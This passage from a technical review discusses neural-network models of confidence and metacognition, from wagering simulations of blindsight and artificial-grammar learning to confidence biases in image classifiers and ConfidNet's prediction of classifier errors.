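| Networks, short training | 36.5 | 8.5 | 35.5 | 19.5 | 2.4 |
| People, explicit | 53.2 | 7.3 | 20.1 | 19.4 | 7.0 |
| Networks, long training | 63.5 | 0.5 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Here the calculated odds ratios fit much better. They rise from 1.6 to 7.0 in people and from 2.4 to 5.5 in the networks, so the simulation reproduces a gain in sensitivity as well as a greater readiness to bet high.

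The fit is fragile, though, because the long-trained networks were wrong on only 2 per cent of trials, and the estimate of how they bet on errors comes from splitting that 2 per cent into 0.5 and 1.5. If the simulated figures are rounded to the nearest half per cent, as they seem to be, rounding alone would allow an odds ratio anywhere from about 3 to 13. The human figures for the explicit condition are also inexact, since Pasquali and colleagues extrapolated them from a graph.

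The share of advantageous wagers, which Pasquali and colleagues report as rising from 56 to 65 per cent with longer training, is even less informative. Blind betting would score 48 per cent after short training. After long training, the networks were 98 per cent accurate and bet high on 64 per cent of trials, up from 45. Blind betting at those rates would score 63 per cent, so the networks barely beat it. Their score rose mainly because they bet high more often when almost every answer was right.

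Oddly, networks with 98 per cent accuracy still bet low on more than a third of their correct answers. The pre-training rule may be responsible. If the first-order network rejects an ungrammatical string by failing to reproduce it, the rejection is correct and should get a high bet. But in pre-training on random patterns, the second-order network learned to bet low when the first-order network's output did not match its input. Pasquali and colleagues want a high bet to mean that the network knows whether it knows, which includes knowing that a string is unfamiliar, and a rule based on matching does not obviously teach that.

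The implicit condition also may not have been purely implicit for people. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, point out that the 2007 volunteers sorted above chance even when they bet low, which suggests unconscious knowledge, but were more accurate when they bet high, which suggests some conscious knowledge. In the table, people were right on 85 per cent of high bets and 77 per cent of low ones.

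### Gambling from hidden units

The comparator has no use in the gambling task because the inputs do not include the correct choice of deck, so there is nothing to subtract the output from. Pasquali and colleagues therefore went back to the wiring of the 2007 wagering network, which reads hidden units.

The first-order network chooses one of four decks and learns from the win or loss that follows. The second-order network learns to bet high when the card wins and low when it loses. Both networks adjust all their connections at the same time, during the game. Two sets of 15 network pairs differ only in the second-order network's learning rate. With a low rate, good betting lags behind good deck choice, as it did in people who were not asked about their strategy. With a high rate, betting follows deck choice closely, as it did in people who answered questions about their strategy. The results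 appear as learning curves, which do not give the counts needed for an odds ratio.

Changing only the second-order learning rate fits the human result in one respect, because the questions had improved people's bets without changing their deck choices. However, the simulation does not explain why a question about average winnings should act like a faster learning rate.

Pasquali and colleagues regard the gambling simulation as the weaker sort of metacognition, even though it is their only design that reads hidden units. People in the gambling task get feedback on every bet as soon as they turn the card, so they could learn to bet well by trial and error without any awareness of why. On this account, the second-order network's knowledge is "in" the system but not available "for" it, because the network does not represent the accuracy of the first-order network's knowledge.

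### Standing outside the causal chain

This judgement rests on a requirement that Pasquali and colleagues take from Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner. Someone can represent the content of their knowledge, for example that a stimulus is on the left, without representing that they know it rather than guess it. Knowledge is "attitude-explicit" when the person also represents that they know it. Pasquali and colleagues argue that this requires access to first-order knowledge by a route independent of the causal chain that produces the answer.

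Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans distinguish two kinds of independence. The comparator provides causal independence, because the differences it computes play no part in choosing the answer. Pre-training on random patterns adds independence of content, because the second-order network learns to bet without reference to any particular task. The grammar pair has both kinds, the blindsight pair has only causal independence, and the gambling pair has neither. *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, their 2009 conference version of the work, describes the comparator's representations as "innate and unsupervised" and holds that only their use in wagering has to be learned.

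The argument against hidden-unit readers is not convincing as it stands. A network that reads hidden units and learns from labels of "right" and "wrong" does output an estimate of accuracy, whatever route the information takes. The gambling network was instead trained to predict whether the next card would win. That is closer to a first-order question than to "Did I choose well?", because a good deck sometimes produces a losing card. The network's failure to represent accuracy could therefore come from its training target rather than from its access to the hidden state.

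The comparator is also less general than the claims of independence suggest, because it works only where the correct output is already present in the input. A digit classifier takes in pixels and outputs one of ten names, so its input and output can't be compared unit by unit. For tasks like that, the design that Pasquali and colleagues consider metacognitive is unavailable, and a second-order network has to use the one they consider inferior.

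### One signal or two

Because of the independence requirement, the comparator models conflict with signal detection theory, which most researchers use to analyse decisions of this kind. In the theory's simplest form, an observer receives a noisy signal s and reports a stimulus if s is above a criterion c. The same s then determines the bet, which is high if s is more than some distance k from c on either side, so confidence depends only on how strong the evidence was.

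In a comparator model, the bet depends on how well the first-order network reproduced its input, so a strong signal that the autoencoder reproduces badly can get a lower bet than a weak signal it reproduces faithfully. Pasquali and colleagues call this a difference between signal strength and signal coherence, and they think it favours theories in which an answer and the confidence in it depend on partly separate pathways. Timmermans and colleagues add that the comparator represents the error in more detail than the single total a network uses in training. The second-order network can therefore treat two reproductions differently when they have the same total error but fail on different units.

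Rival evidence comes from Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau, who compared signal detection models and found that a hierarchical one, with its two levels in series, did better than one with two separate channels. Timmermans and colleagues report this result but answer that signal detection describes how people behave without explaining how a brain comes to have criteria. They argue that a network that learns at least begins to explain this. They also deny that a bet is simply a first-order decision repeated one level up. A person who says "guess" means that the other answer could just as well have been right, not that the one given was wrong.

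Those complaints are reasonable, but the reanalysis of the grammar networks gives little support to the idea of separate routes. The second-order network's weights were frozen throughout, yet its sensitivity still rose as the first-order network learned. Timmermans and colleagues observe that a purely hierarchical model would have predicted the same thing. The blindsight networks support the idea better, because early in training their bets were highly sensitive while first-order performance was poor.

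They also regret that each response takes only a single step. If a deep network took time to reach an answer, a second-order network could predict the answer before it was complete, and perhaps influence it. A rebuild of the blindsight and grammar models in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) adds a cascade model.

### What a bet measures

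All of this assumes that bets are a fair guide to people's awareness, which Anil Seth denied soon after the 2007 experiments appeared. He argued that wagering measures a person's judgement about a decision (metacognitive content) rather than the experience of seeing something (sensory consciousness). In his view, conscious content is subjective by nature, so behaviour cannot measure it directly and "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job". A method such as wagering would need an explicit theory connecting bets to experience.

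*Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008), the experimenters' reply, states in its subtitle that experiments show what wagering measures. But experiments can show only what bets correlate with, and someone still has to decide which of those correlates is awareness. Several later results also suggest that bets reflect more than knowledge.

In a separate task, GY had to say whether a stimulus was present. He was right 70 per cent of the time, according to Koch, but bet high on only 48 per cent of his correct answers. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* reports that changing the size of the stakes is enough to raise or lower such a percentage. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) criticises the 2007 study's chi-square test for not allowing for partial independence between bets and accuracy, which is what GY showed in the retest.

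Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal detection model could mimic GY's behaviour using the same sensory evidence for his answers and his bets. Persaud replied that wagering does not assume two sources of evidence. If GY used the same information for both, he used it well when answering but not when betting, which Persaud finds hard to explain without a lack of awareness. The blindsight simulation offers one explanation. Its noisy networks could still distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones but bet low on most answers of either kind, so, like GY, they would have won less than they could have.

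Seth later tested wagering with Dienes. Seventy students learned an artificial grammar, and then 40 of them bet one or two sweets on each answer while the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, at 65 and 67 per cent. The bettors chose one sweet 63 per cent of the time, while the other group said they were guessing 46 per cent of the time. The bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than the verbal reports did. More risk-averse students, who would pay less for a lottery ticket, also appeared to have less conscious knowledge when they bet, but not when they described their confidence in words. Dienes and Seth therefore proposed a "no-loss" version, in which people choose between betting on their answer and betting on a random process, and risk aversion did not affect the results. GY made the same kind of choice in 2011,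 between his own answer and a coin flip.

Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) were more sceptical of bets and confidence ratings, concluding that both seem less suited to measuring consciousness than asking people directly about their experience. Two of the group, Timmermans and Cleeremans, were also among the modellers.

In 2009 the modellers had tried to settle the dispute by looking at causes. Pasquali and colleagues accepted that no behavioural measure is purely objective or purely subjective. They proposed that a bet is a subjective measure when it relies on an independent mechanism like the comparator, and an objective one when it could have been learned by reinforcement, as in the gambling task. But an experimenter who watches someone bet cannot tell which mechanism produced the bet. Both kinds of network can learn to bet advantageously, and Pasquali and colleagues consider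 it obvious that none of the networks is conscious.

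## A trained confidence output that reproduces human biases

The 2007 and 2010 networks placed bets about small artificial patterns, and their designers set up the training to reproduce particular human results. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) gave an ordinary image classifier a second output and trained it only to predict whether the classifier's answer was right. Its confidence showed several of the same biases as people's, though nobody had built them in.

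### One hidden state, two outputs

In the version for handwritten digits, six layers turn an image into a hidden state of 100 numbers. One output layer converts these into probabilities for the ten digits, and another converts them into a confidence score between 0 and 1. The training labels for the score again come from an answer key.

Webb and colleagues adjust all the weights to reduce the sum of the classifier's error and the error in the confidence score. Training the confidence output therefore also affects the hidden state it takes as input, which cannot happen when a second-order network is attached to a frozen classifier.

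They trained 100 networks from different random starts on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each time a digit was shown, the program picked a contrast between 0.1 and 1 and a noise level between 1 and 2, then used these to dim the digit and add random values to its pixels. Other networks learned to classify photographs of ten kinds of object. A third group learned only from rewards to judge whether a striped patch tilted left or right. This group had no confidence output but could opt out of a decision for a smaller, guaranteed reward, so opting out took the place of a low bet.

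### The positive evidence bias

Suppose an image shows a 4 on top of a 6, and someone has to say which is brighter. On one trial the evidence is 2 units for the 4 and 1 for the 6, and on another it is 3 and 2. If the evidence averages 1 unit for the brighter digit and 0 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, only the difference between the two values matters. The answer "4" therefore has a 73 per cent chance of being right on either trial.

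Confidence should be the same too, but people tend to be surer on the second trial, an effect psychologists call the positive evidence bias. People seem to base their confidence on the evidence for the option they chose, which rose from 2 to 3, and to neglect the evidence against it, which rose by the same amount.

Webb and colleagues tested for the bias in two ways, each time choosing contrasts that kept accuracy level.

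| Test with digits | Weaker images | Stronger images | Accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit in noise | contrast 0.27, noise 1 | contrast 0.54, noise 2 | about 55% |
| Two overlapping digits | contrasts 0.50 and 0.27 | contrasts 1.00 and 0.70 | about 75% |

Confidence was higher for the stronger images in both tests, with photographs as well as digits, and the networks trained on rewards opted out less often. The effect was small, with average confidence differing by 0.05 in the first digit test.

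### Other human patterns

People get better at telling two stimuli apart when one keeps a fixed contrast and the other gets stronger. But when they choose the fixed stimulus, their confidence predicts less well whether they are right. The networks showed the same pattern when one digit stayed at a contrast of 0.36 and the other rose from 0.05 to 0.81. Webb and colleagues added noise to the confidence score to match the human results more closely, but the basic pattern appeared without it.

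They also damaged the trained networks by adding noise. Noise in the first layer lowered accuracy but raised confidence, as weak magnetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex does in people. Noise in the last hidden layer harmed confidence more than accuracy, which matches the effect of stimulating part of the prefrontal cortex.

To imitate blindsight, they cut activity in the first layer to 1 per cent of normal. The networks could still tell digits apart, but their confidence was low and no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. This result is closer to patient GY's original results than the 2010 simulation, in which the bets became cautious but still tracked accuracy. One possible reason is that the confidence output was not trained on signals that faint.

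One simulation did not reproduce the human result. Damage to some frontal areas can impair people's confidence judgements without affecting their decisions, but damage to the networks' last hidden layer did not have this selective effect.

### Changing the training images

Webb and colleagues then trained new networks on different mixtures of contrast and noise and repeated the first digit test.

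| Training images | Extra confidence for the stronger test images |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise both vary | 0.05 |
| Contrast varies, noise is fixed | 0.27 |
| Noise varies, contrast is fixed | negative (the bias reverses) |
| Noise rises in proportion to contrast | no detectable difference |

When noise was fixed, a bright digit reliably indicated a correct answer. When contrast was fixed, low noise was the reliable indicator, and the weaker test images have less noise. When noise rose in proportion to contrast, brighter digits were no easier to read, so brightness did not indicate whether the answer would be correct.

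The confidence scores generally worked best on the kind of images the network had trained on. The confidence output has learned what usually accompanies a right answer, and the test is designed to break that relationship, so in that sense the bias is not a mistake.

Webb and colleagues used a separate network to compress each image to two numbers and calculated the best possible confidence given the training images. This "ideal observer" explained 89 per cent of the variation in the networks' confidence across pairs of overlapping digits, close to the ceiling of about 90 per cent for any model. A rule that counts only the evidence for the choice explained 82 per cent, and a rule that uses the balance of evidence explained 42 per cent.

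The hidden states show that the bias requires little extra computation. In networks trained on two digits, such as 3 and 9, over 97 per cent of the variation lay along two directions. Position along the first represented the answer, with clear 3s at one end and clear 9s at the other. Position along the second represented confidence and was close to the distance from the midpoint of the first. A single output layer could not have computed that distance from the first direction alone, since confidence has to be high at both ends. Joint training probably led the earlier layers to compute it.

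The probability that the classifier assigned to its own answer showed the same biases as the confidence score, so the biases here do not require a second-order output. A human-like pattern of overconfidence is therefore poor evidence of human-like self-awareness. A trained confidence output reflects the statistics of its training images, and these can make its errors look human without any extra mechanism for awareness.

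The networks show that experience could produce the bias, but it is less certain that people acquire it in the same way. Hakwan Lau, one of the modellers, attributed the bias to the statistics of natural images in a research highlight from the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2023), and said that brains presumably learn it too. But the modellers chose the random pixel noise and the range of contrasts, and other choices removed or reversed the bias.

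Evidence from people is mixed on whether confidence reflects prior knowledge. *Priors for natural image statistics inform confidence in perceptual decisions* (2025) used the statistics of natural images instead of teaching participants an arbitrary distribution, and concluded that confidence draws on those statistics. In *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, people judged the tilt of noisy stimuli and knew which tilts to expect in each block of 120 trials, but their confidence did not appear to reflect this knowledge. Both findings could be right if confidence reflects years of visual experience and adapts slowly to a new task.

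### How many alternatives?

In *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces*, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2024) trace the bias to the number of possibilities an observer considers. Their observer must choose between two options but considers more than two, and reports the probability of the chosen option among all of them. With the averages and standard deviations assumed above, this probability comes from the same softmax formula, applied to the evidence for each possibility instead of a classifier's output scores.

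For the two trials with the 4 and the 6, and no evidence for any other digit, the formula gives:

| Evidence for 4 and 6 | Confidence, two possibilities | Confidence, ten possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

More evidence for both the 4 and the 6 makes the other eight digits less likely, so confidence in "4" rises even though the choice between 4 and 6 is no clearer. On the first trial, with ten possibilities, confidence is almost four times as sensitive to evidence for the 4 as to evidence for the 6.

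Including the other digits is rational only for someone who thinks they are possible, although Kozyra and colleagues call it rational here. Anyone who knows the answer is 4 or 6 should leave them out, and in the simulations, including them made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy.

To test the idea in Webb's networks, they trained new ones on between two and ten digits. The bias grew with the number of digits. They then froze an encoder (the layers that produce the hidden state) trained on all ten digits and retrained only the two outputs. At matched accuracy, average confidence was 0.62 for the stronger images and 0.59 for the weaker ones. This gap also grew with the number of digits used to train the outputs. A gap of about 0.02 remained even when the outputs had learned only two digits, where the formula predicts none, so the number of alternatives can't be the whole explanation.

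When people have to pick the circle with fewer dots instead of the one with more, their bias reverses at once. The formula predicts this reversal, but Webb's networks would presumably need retraining to reproduce it, which is awkward for Webb's account.

### A rule of thumb, neglected noise or a separate stage

An older explanation is that people compare the evidence for both options when they decide, but judge their confidence by a poor rule of thumb that counts only the evidence for their choice. *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) gives a counterexample in which people judge which of two circles has more dots. In a simulation with 100 dots against 80, the answers were right 83 per cent of the time, and the rule gave high confidence in 27 per cent of them. With 100 against 99, accuracy fell to 52 per cent, but the share of high-confidence answers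 rose to 43 per cent because the winning circle tended to produce more evidence. Real people become less confident when the choice gets that much harder.

Rahnev prefers an explanation called variance neglect, in which people don't fully account for how noisy their evidence is. Suppose the evidence favours the right answer by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a person reports high confidence whenever it favours either answer by more than 2 units. They will be right 84 per cent of the time and report high confidence 16 per cent of the time. If the average and the standard deviation both double, accuracy stays at 84 per cent, but they report high confidence 52 per cent of the time.

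Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, found this pattern in three kinds of image network. Stronger images made the internal evidence more variable, and confidence rose even when accuracy did not. This is compatible with Webb's account, which also suggests where the neglect comes from, because when only noise varied during training, the networks learned to allow for it and their bias reversed.

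Other models compute confidence in a separate stage. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* adds noise that affects only confidence, and a "boost" from information that the decision did not use. Rahnev objects that extra noise averages out over many trials, so it can explain why confidence predicts accuracy poorly, but usually not why confidence is higher in one condition than another. The effects of frontal damage that Webb and colleagues could not reproduce are better evidence for a separate stage.

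*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* (Mazor, Charles and colleagues, 2023) tested four rational models that assume no metacognitive bias. Two reproduced the positive evidence bias, but none explained why people were more confident that a bright stimulus was present when another was unusually dark.

In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) compared formulas for confidence with human ratings. Sixty people identified noisy digits from 1 to 8 and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A network called RTNet did the same task, accumulating noisy evidence until one digit reached a threshold. Of seven formulas for turning RTNet's evidence into confidence, the difference in evidence between the two strongest digits fit the human ratings best. It clearly beat both the rule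 of thumb and the probability of the chosen digit.

This difference is the same for 2 against 1 as for 3 against 2, so it produces the positive evidence bias only when combined with something like variance neglect. Shekhar and colleagues did not include a trained confidence output such as Webb's among the seven formulas. All seven wrongly predicted noticeably higher confidence when people were told to favour accuracy over speed.

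*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar tests of Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, on contrast, size and shape. A confidence measure, calculated from the model's answer scores, predicted accuracy even among stimuli of similar strength, with odds ratios of 4.3 for size and 7.2 for shape. The measure therefore reflected more than how easy the stimulus was, although the study used no second-order network.

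### Learning how noisy one's own evidence is

If people neglect noise, one would like to know how a brain estimates it in the first place. Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that it combines an estimate of the noise in its current representation with a learned expectation of how noisy such representations usually are. In Bayesian form:

p(noise | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | noise) × p(noise)

The last term is the expectation, and a confidence report reflects the combined result on the left. Someone who expects a noise level of 1 and meets a level of 2 might estimate it at 1.5 and so be too confident, a case of partial variance neglect. Peters and a colleague had earlier found that wrong expectations about noise in central and peripheral vision could explain why people's subjective reports there do not match their accuracy.

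Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, also treat confidence as learned. Nobody could learn the chance of being right separately for every combination of evidence and response time, so their model approximates it. One parameter represents how reliable a person takes the evidence to be, and another represents general over- or underconfidence.

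Webb's confidence score is closest to the combined judgement that Peters and Azimi Asrari describe. Anything the network has learned about typical noise is spread through its weights, so there is no separate expectation about noise for a researcher to read out.

Peters and Azimi Asrari looked for such expectations in brain scans from an experiment in which people learned to steer their own brain activity towards a hidden target pattern. The only guidance people got was feedback on how close they were. Peters and Azimi Asrari trained a model called NERD to remove noise from the scans step by step, as image generators do. The noise distributions it learned captured some of the differences in how well people did the task. Peters and Azimi Asrari hypothesize that people also do the task by learning about and reducing their own neural noise, and the result is evidence about expectations only if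 that is true.

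## ConfidNet: predicting a classifier's errors from its features

Webb and colleagues trained a classifier and its confidence output together, but an engineer who already has a working classifier usually wants to add a confidence score without changing the classifier's answers. Corbière, Thome and colleagues did this with a second network, ConfidNet, in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). Several of them worked at the research lab of the car-parts maker Valeo, and they wanted a car to detect likely mistakes in its own vision system so that it could switch to another sensor or hand over to a person. ConfidNet remains a standard point of comparison, for example in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025).

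### The probability of the correct class

The usual confidence score for a classifier is its maximum class probability, the probability it gives to the class it chose. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that this score tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. It was still the standard baseline in 2026, according to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026). But the score can be high for errors too. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 86 per cent on its wrong answers and 91 per cent on images of random noise.

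Corbière and colleagues proposed instead using the true class probability, the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.55 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.10 for "horse", so it answers "cat".

| Animal in the picture | Answer | Maximum class probability | True class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Dog | wrong | 0.55 | 0.35 |
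| Horse | wrong | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The classifier's outputs are identical in all three cases, so no formula applied to those outputs can separate the right answer from the wrong ones. The true class probability separates the answers, but only because it uses the label.

With K classes, it comes with two guarantees:

- If it is above 1/2, the answer is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can beat the correct class.
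- If it is below 1/K, the answer is wrong. If the correct class had the highest probability, all K probabilities would be below 1/K and would add up to less than 1.

When the true class probability is between 1/K and 1/2, the classifier could be right or wrong. The dog's 0.35 is in this range, and a classifier that gave 0.35 to the correct class and 0.33 and 0.32 to the others would be right with the same score. The range widens with more classes, running from 0.01 to 0.5 for a hundred. Corbière and colleagues found little overlap between correct and incorrect predictions in practice. They suggest this is because modern networks are overconfident, and a network that gives nearly all its probability to one class will have a true class probability near 1 or 0.

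The guarantees have limited practical use because calculating the true class probability requires the label, and anyone with the label could simply check the answer. ConfidNet has to estimate the probability without the label, and the guarantees do not cover an estimate. Corbière's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), gives the example of a blurry 3 from a house number that the classifier read as a 9. The maximum class probability was 0.93. ConfidNet's estimate was 0.74, which is better but still well above 1/2 for a wrong answer.

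### Training

The training has four steps:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, then freeze its weights.
2. Attach ConfidNet, a stack of five fully connected layers, to the classifier's penultimate layer. ConfidNet outputs a single number between 0 and 1.
3. Run the training images through the classifier and use the labels to look up the true class probability for each one. Adjust ConfidNet's weights to bring its output close to that number.
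4. Copy the classifier's encoder and fine-tune the copy together with ConfidNet.

Write c(i) for ConfidNet's output on image i and t(i) for the true class probability. Steps 3 and 4 minimise the average squared error over N images:

L = [(c(1) − t(1))² + … + (c(N) − t(N))²] / N

This loss is lowest when c equals the average target among images with the same features. Suppose pictures with the features in the example really are cats 55 per cent of the time, dogs 35 per cent and horses 10 per cent. The average target is then 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10², or 0.435. Anyone could calculate that from the classifier's outputs, so a second network would add no information.

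ConfidNet could even do slight harm. If outputs of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 were equally accurate, their average target would be 0.49. ConfidNet would then rank an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right above one with a 55 per cent chance. So ConfidNet can improve on the maximum class probability only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong and its features contain some sign of the mistake.

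### Results

The main measure in these experiments is AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are the items to find. Calculating it involves ranking the answers from least to most confident and flagging them one at a time. At each step, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that have been flagged.

In the six-answer example from the first section, the answer with the lowest confidence (0.40) is wrong, so precision starts at 1. The other error ranks fourth, so two of the four lowest-confidence answers are wrong and precision there is 0.5. Averaging the precision at each error, a common way to estimate the area, gives 0.75. A random ranking scores about the error rate, which is one third here.

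AUROC can look excellent when errors are rare, even if most flags are false alarms. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors in 10,000 answers, and a cut-off flags 180 of them along with only 5 per cent of the right answers, or 490. Nearly three quarters of the flags are then false alarms, which AUPR-Error penalises heavily.

The table gives the 2019 results as percentages. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. In the road scenes, the classifier labels every pixel.

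| Test | AUPR-Error, maximum class probability | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet | AUROC, maximum class probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.4 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 35.1 | 45.9 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| House numbers | 48.2 | 50.7 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 91.5 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
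| Road scenes | 48.5 | 50.5 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

ConfidNet scores highest every time, but its lead is large only on MNIST. Scores on CIFAR-100 are high mostly because the classifier was weaker. It was wrong on about a third of new images, so even a random ranking would score around 34.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the image classification tests and averaged five runs. The maximum class probability now scored 47.3 on the first MNIST test, so ConfidNet's lead fell from about 20 points to 12. Its lead on CIFAR-10 grew slightly, to 5.4 points. However, an outside benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues (2023), cited in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025), still ranked the maximum class probability best across many datasets and networks.

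The choice of target accounts for part of the gain. When Corbière and colleagues trained the same network on labels that only marked each prediction as right or wrong, it scored 48.0 on CIFAR-10, a little over half the way from 45.4 to 49.9. They think the true class probability helps because it is more detailed. It gives nearly correct and badly wrong predictions different targets, which is valuable when there are few errors to learn from.

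### What the copied encoder changes

After step 3, ConfidNet is a second-order network like the g of the first section, because it takes the classifier's hidden state as input. After step 4, its input comes from the copied encoder instead. Corbière and colleagues had to fine-tune a copy because fine-tuning the original encoder would have changed the classifier's answers. They used a very low learning rate to keep the copy close to the original.

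The classifier and the confidence network now process the image without receiving each other's activity. Adding noise to the classifier's hidden layer while it processed a digit might change the answer but would not change the confidence score. The finished ConfidNet therefore no longer uses the states that produced the decision. It is a version of k, the network that receives only the image, although it starts from the classifier's weights and learns from the classifier's mistakes.

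In the 2019 paper, fine-tuning the copy added one to two points of AUPR-Error on the two tests reported. Corbière later reported figures for all six tests.

| Test | Maximum class probability | ConfidNet on the classifier's own features | ConfidNet with a fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 47.3 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 36.1 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
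| House numbers | 46.2 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| Road scenes | 48.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 |

On MNIST, most of the improvement comes from reading the classifier's own features. On CIFAR-10, about two thirds of it comes from the copy. On CIFAR-100, all of it does, and the version that reads the classifier's features does no better than the maximum class probability, though it was 0.7 points ahead in the 2019 figures. So reading the classifier's own features, the properly second-order part of the system, contributed little or nothing on the hardest image classification test.

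A copied encoder also makes the system about twice as large. To check whether size explained the gain, Corbière compared ConfidNet with the averaged output of two classifiers, which scored 48.8 on CIFAR-10 against ConfidNet's 54.0. But neither of those classifiers had been trained to predict errors. A more informative comparison would train a different classifier's encoder on the same targets as ConfidNet. If that worked just as well, access to the first classifier's features would not matter.

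### The shortage of errors

A confidence network learns from the classifier's mistakes, but a good classifier makes few, especially on its training images. On CIFAR-100, the classifier got 95.6 per cent of its training images right but only 66.0 per cent of new ones. ConfidNet trained on those same training images, which the classifier had largely memorised, so it had few errors to learn from.

The obvious remedy is to train ConfidNet on images that the classifier has never processed. Corbière and colleagues tried this by holding out a tenth of the training images.

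| Test | ConfidNet trained on the classifier's training images | ConfidNet trained on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| House numbers | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7 | 73.9 |

The first MNIST score was lower than the 37.7 that the maximum class probability achieves without a second network. A classifier that is more than 97 per cent accurate makes fewer than 180 errors on 6,000 images, a tenth of MNIST. The CIFAR-100 classifier makes about 1,700 errors on its 5,000 held-out images, and the held-out version did slightly better there.

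Holding out more images would supply more errors but leave the classifier with fewer training images. The 2020 paper suggests creating errors artificially, for instance by heavily distorting the training images.

ConfidNet starts training after the classifier is finished, when few errors remain to learn from. The 2007 wagering network did not have this problem at first, because it began learning while the first-order network was still making many errors.

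### ConfidNet and the wagering networks

Corbière and colleagues came to the problem from engineering, but the design is close to the 2007 wagering network.

| | Wagering network (2007) | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | the first network's hidden units | the classifier's penultimate layer, then a copy's |
| What it learns to predict | whether the answer is right | the true class probability |
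| Who supplies the labels | an experimenter with an answer key | whoever labelled the training images |
| What uses its output | nothing | nothing in the tests above; label selection in 2020 |

The evidence for ConfidNet is stronger than for the wagering network, which could score highly by always betting high. A constant confidence score gets only chance level on AUROC and AUPR-Error, so ConfidNet's results on these metrics show that it separates right answers from wrong ones. However, the wagering network is more clearly second-order, because it always takes its input from the units that produce the answer.

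In 2020, Corbière and colleagues used the confidence score to choose training labels. They started with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, trained on images from a computer game, and ran it on unlabeled photographs of real streets. They used the confidence network to select the pixels where the predicted labels were probably right, then trained a new network on those labels as if they were correct. The new network scored 49.9 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, against 48.6 for the best earlier method in their comparison.

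The plain version of ConfidNet scored only 47.6. The rest came from processing the image at several scales and from extra training that made the confidence maps for game images and real photographs resemble each other. Memory limits ruled out a fine-tuned copy of the encoder here, so the confidence network did take the first network's own features as input. Its confidence estimates affected only a successor network, not any answer the first network gave.

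### Other confidence networks

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already built a second network in the paper that established the maximum class probability as a baseline. They added a decoder to a classifier, trained it to reconstruct the classifier's input, and froze both. They then trained further layers, the "abnormality module", to distinguish clean inputs from noisy ones. This module's inputs include the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The module therefore resembles the comparator in the 2010 simulations, but squaring removes the sign that caused problems there.

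The module needs no separately labelled data, because the program that adds the noise also supplies the labels. Its AUROC averaged 97 per cent on speech recordings with background sounds it had not trained on and on speech in another language, against 80 per cent for the maximum class probability. However, the distortion raised the classifier's error rate only from 29.7 to 30.4 per cent. The module was detecting unusual input, but most of the answers it flagged were no worse than usual.

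DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a confidence output jointly with the classifier. They compare it to a student who can ask for hints in an exam at a small cost in marks. During training, the program mixes the classifier's probabilities p(k) with the correct answer y(k), which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

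p′(k) = c·p(k) + (1 − c)·y(k)

A low confidence c brings in more of the correct answer, but it also incurs a penalty of −λ log c. If the true class probability is t, the total loss for an image is

−log(ct + 1 − c) − λ log c

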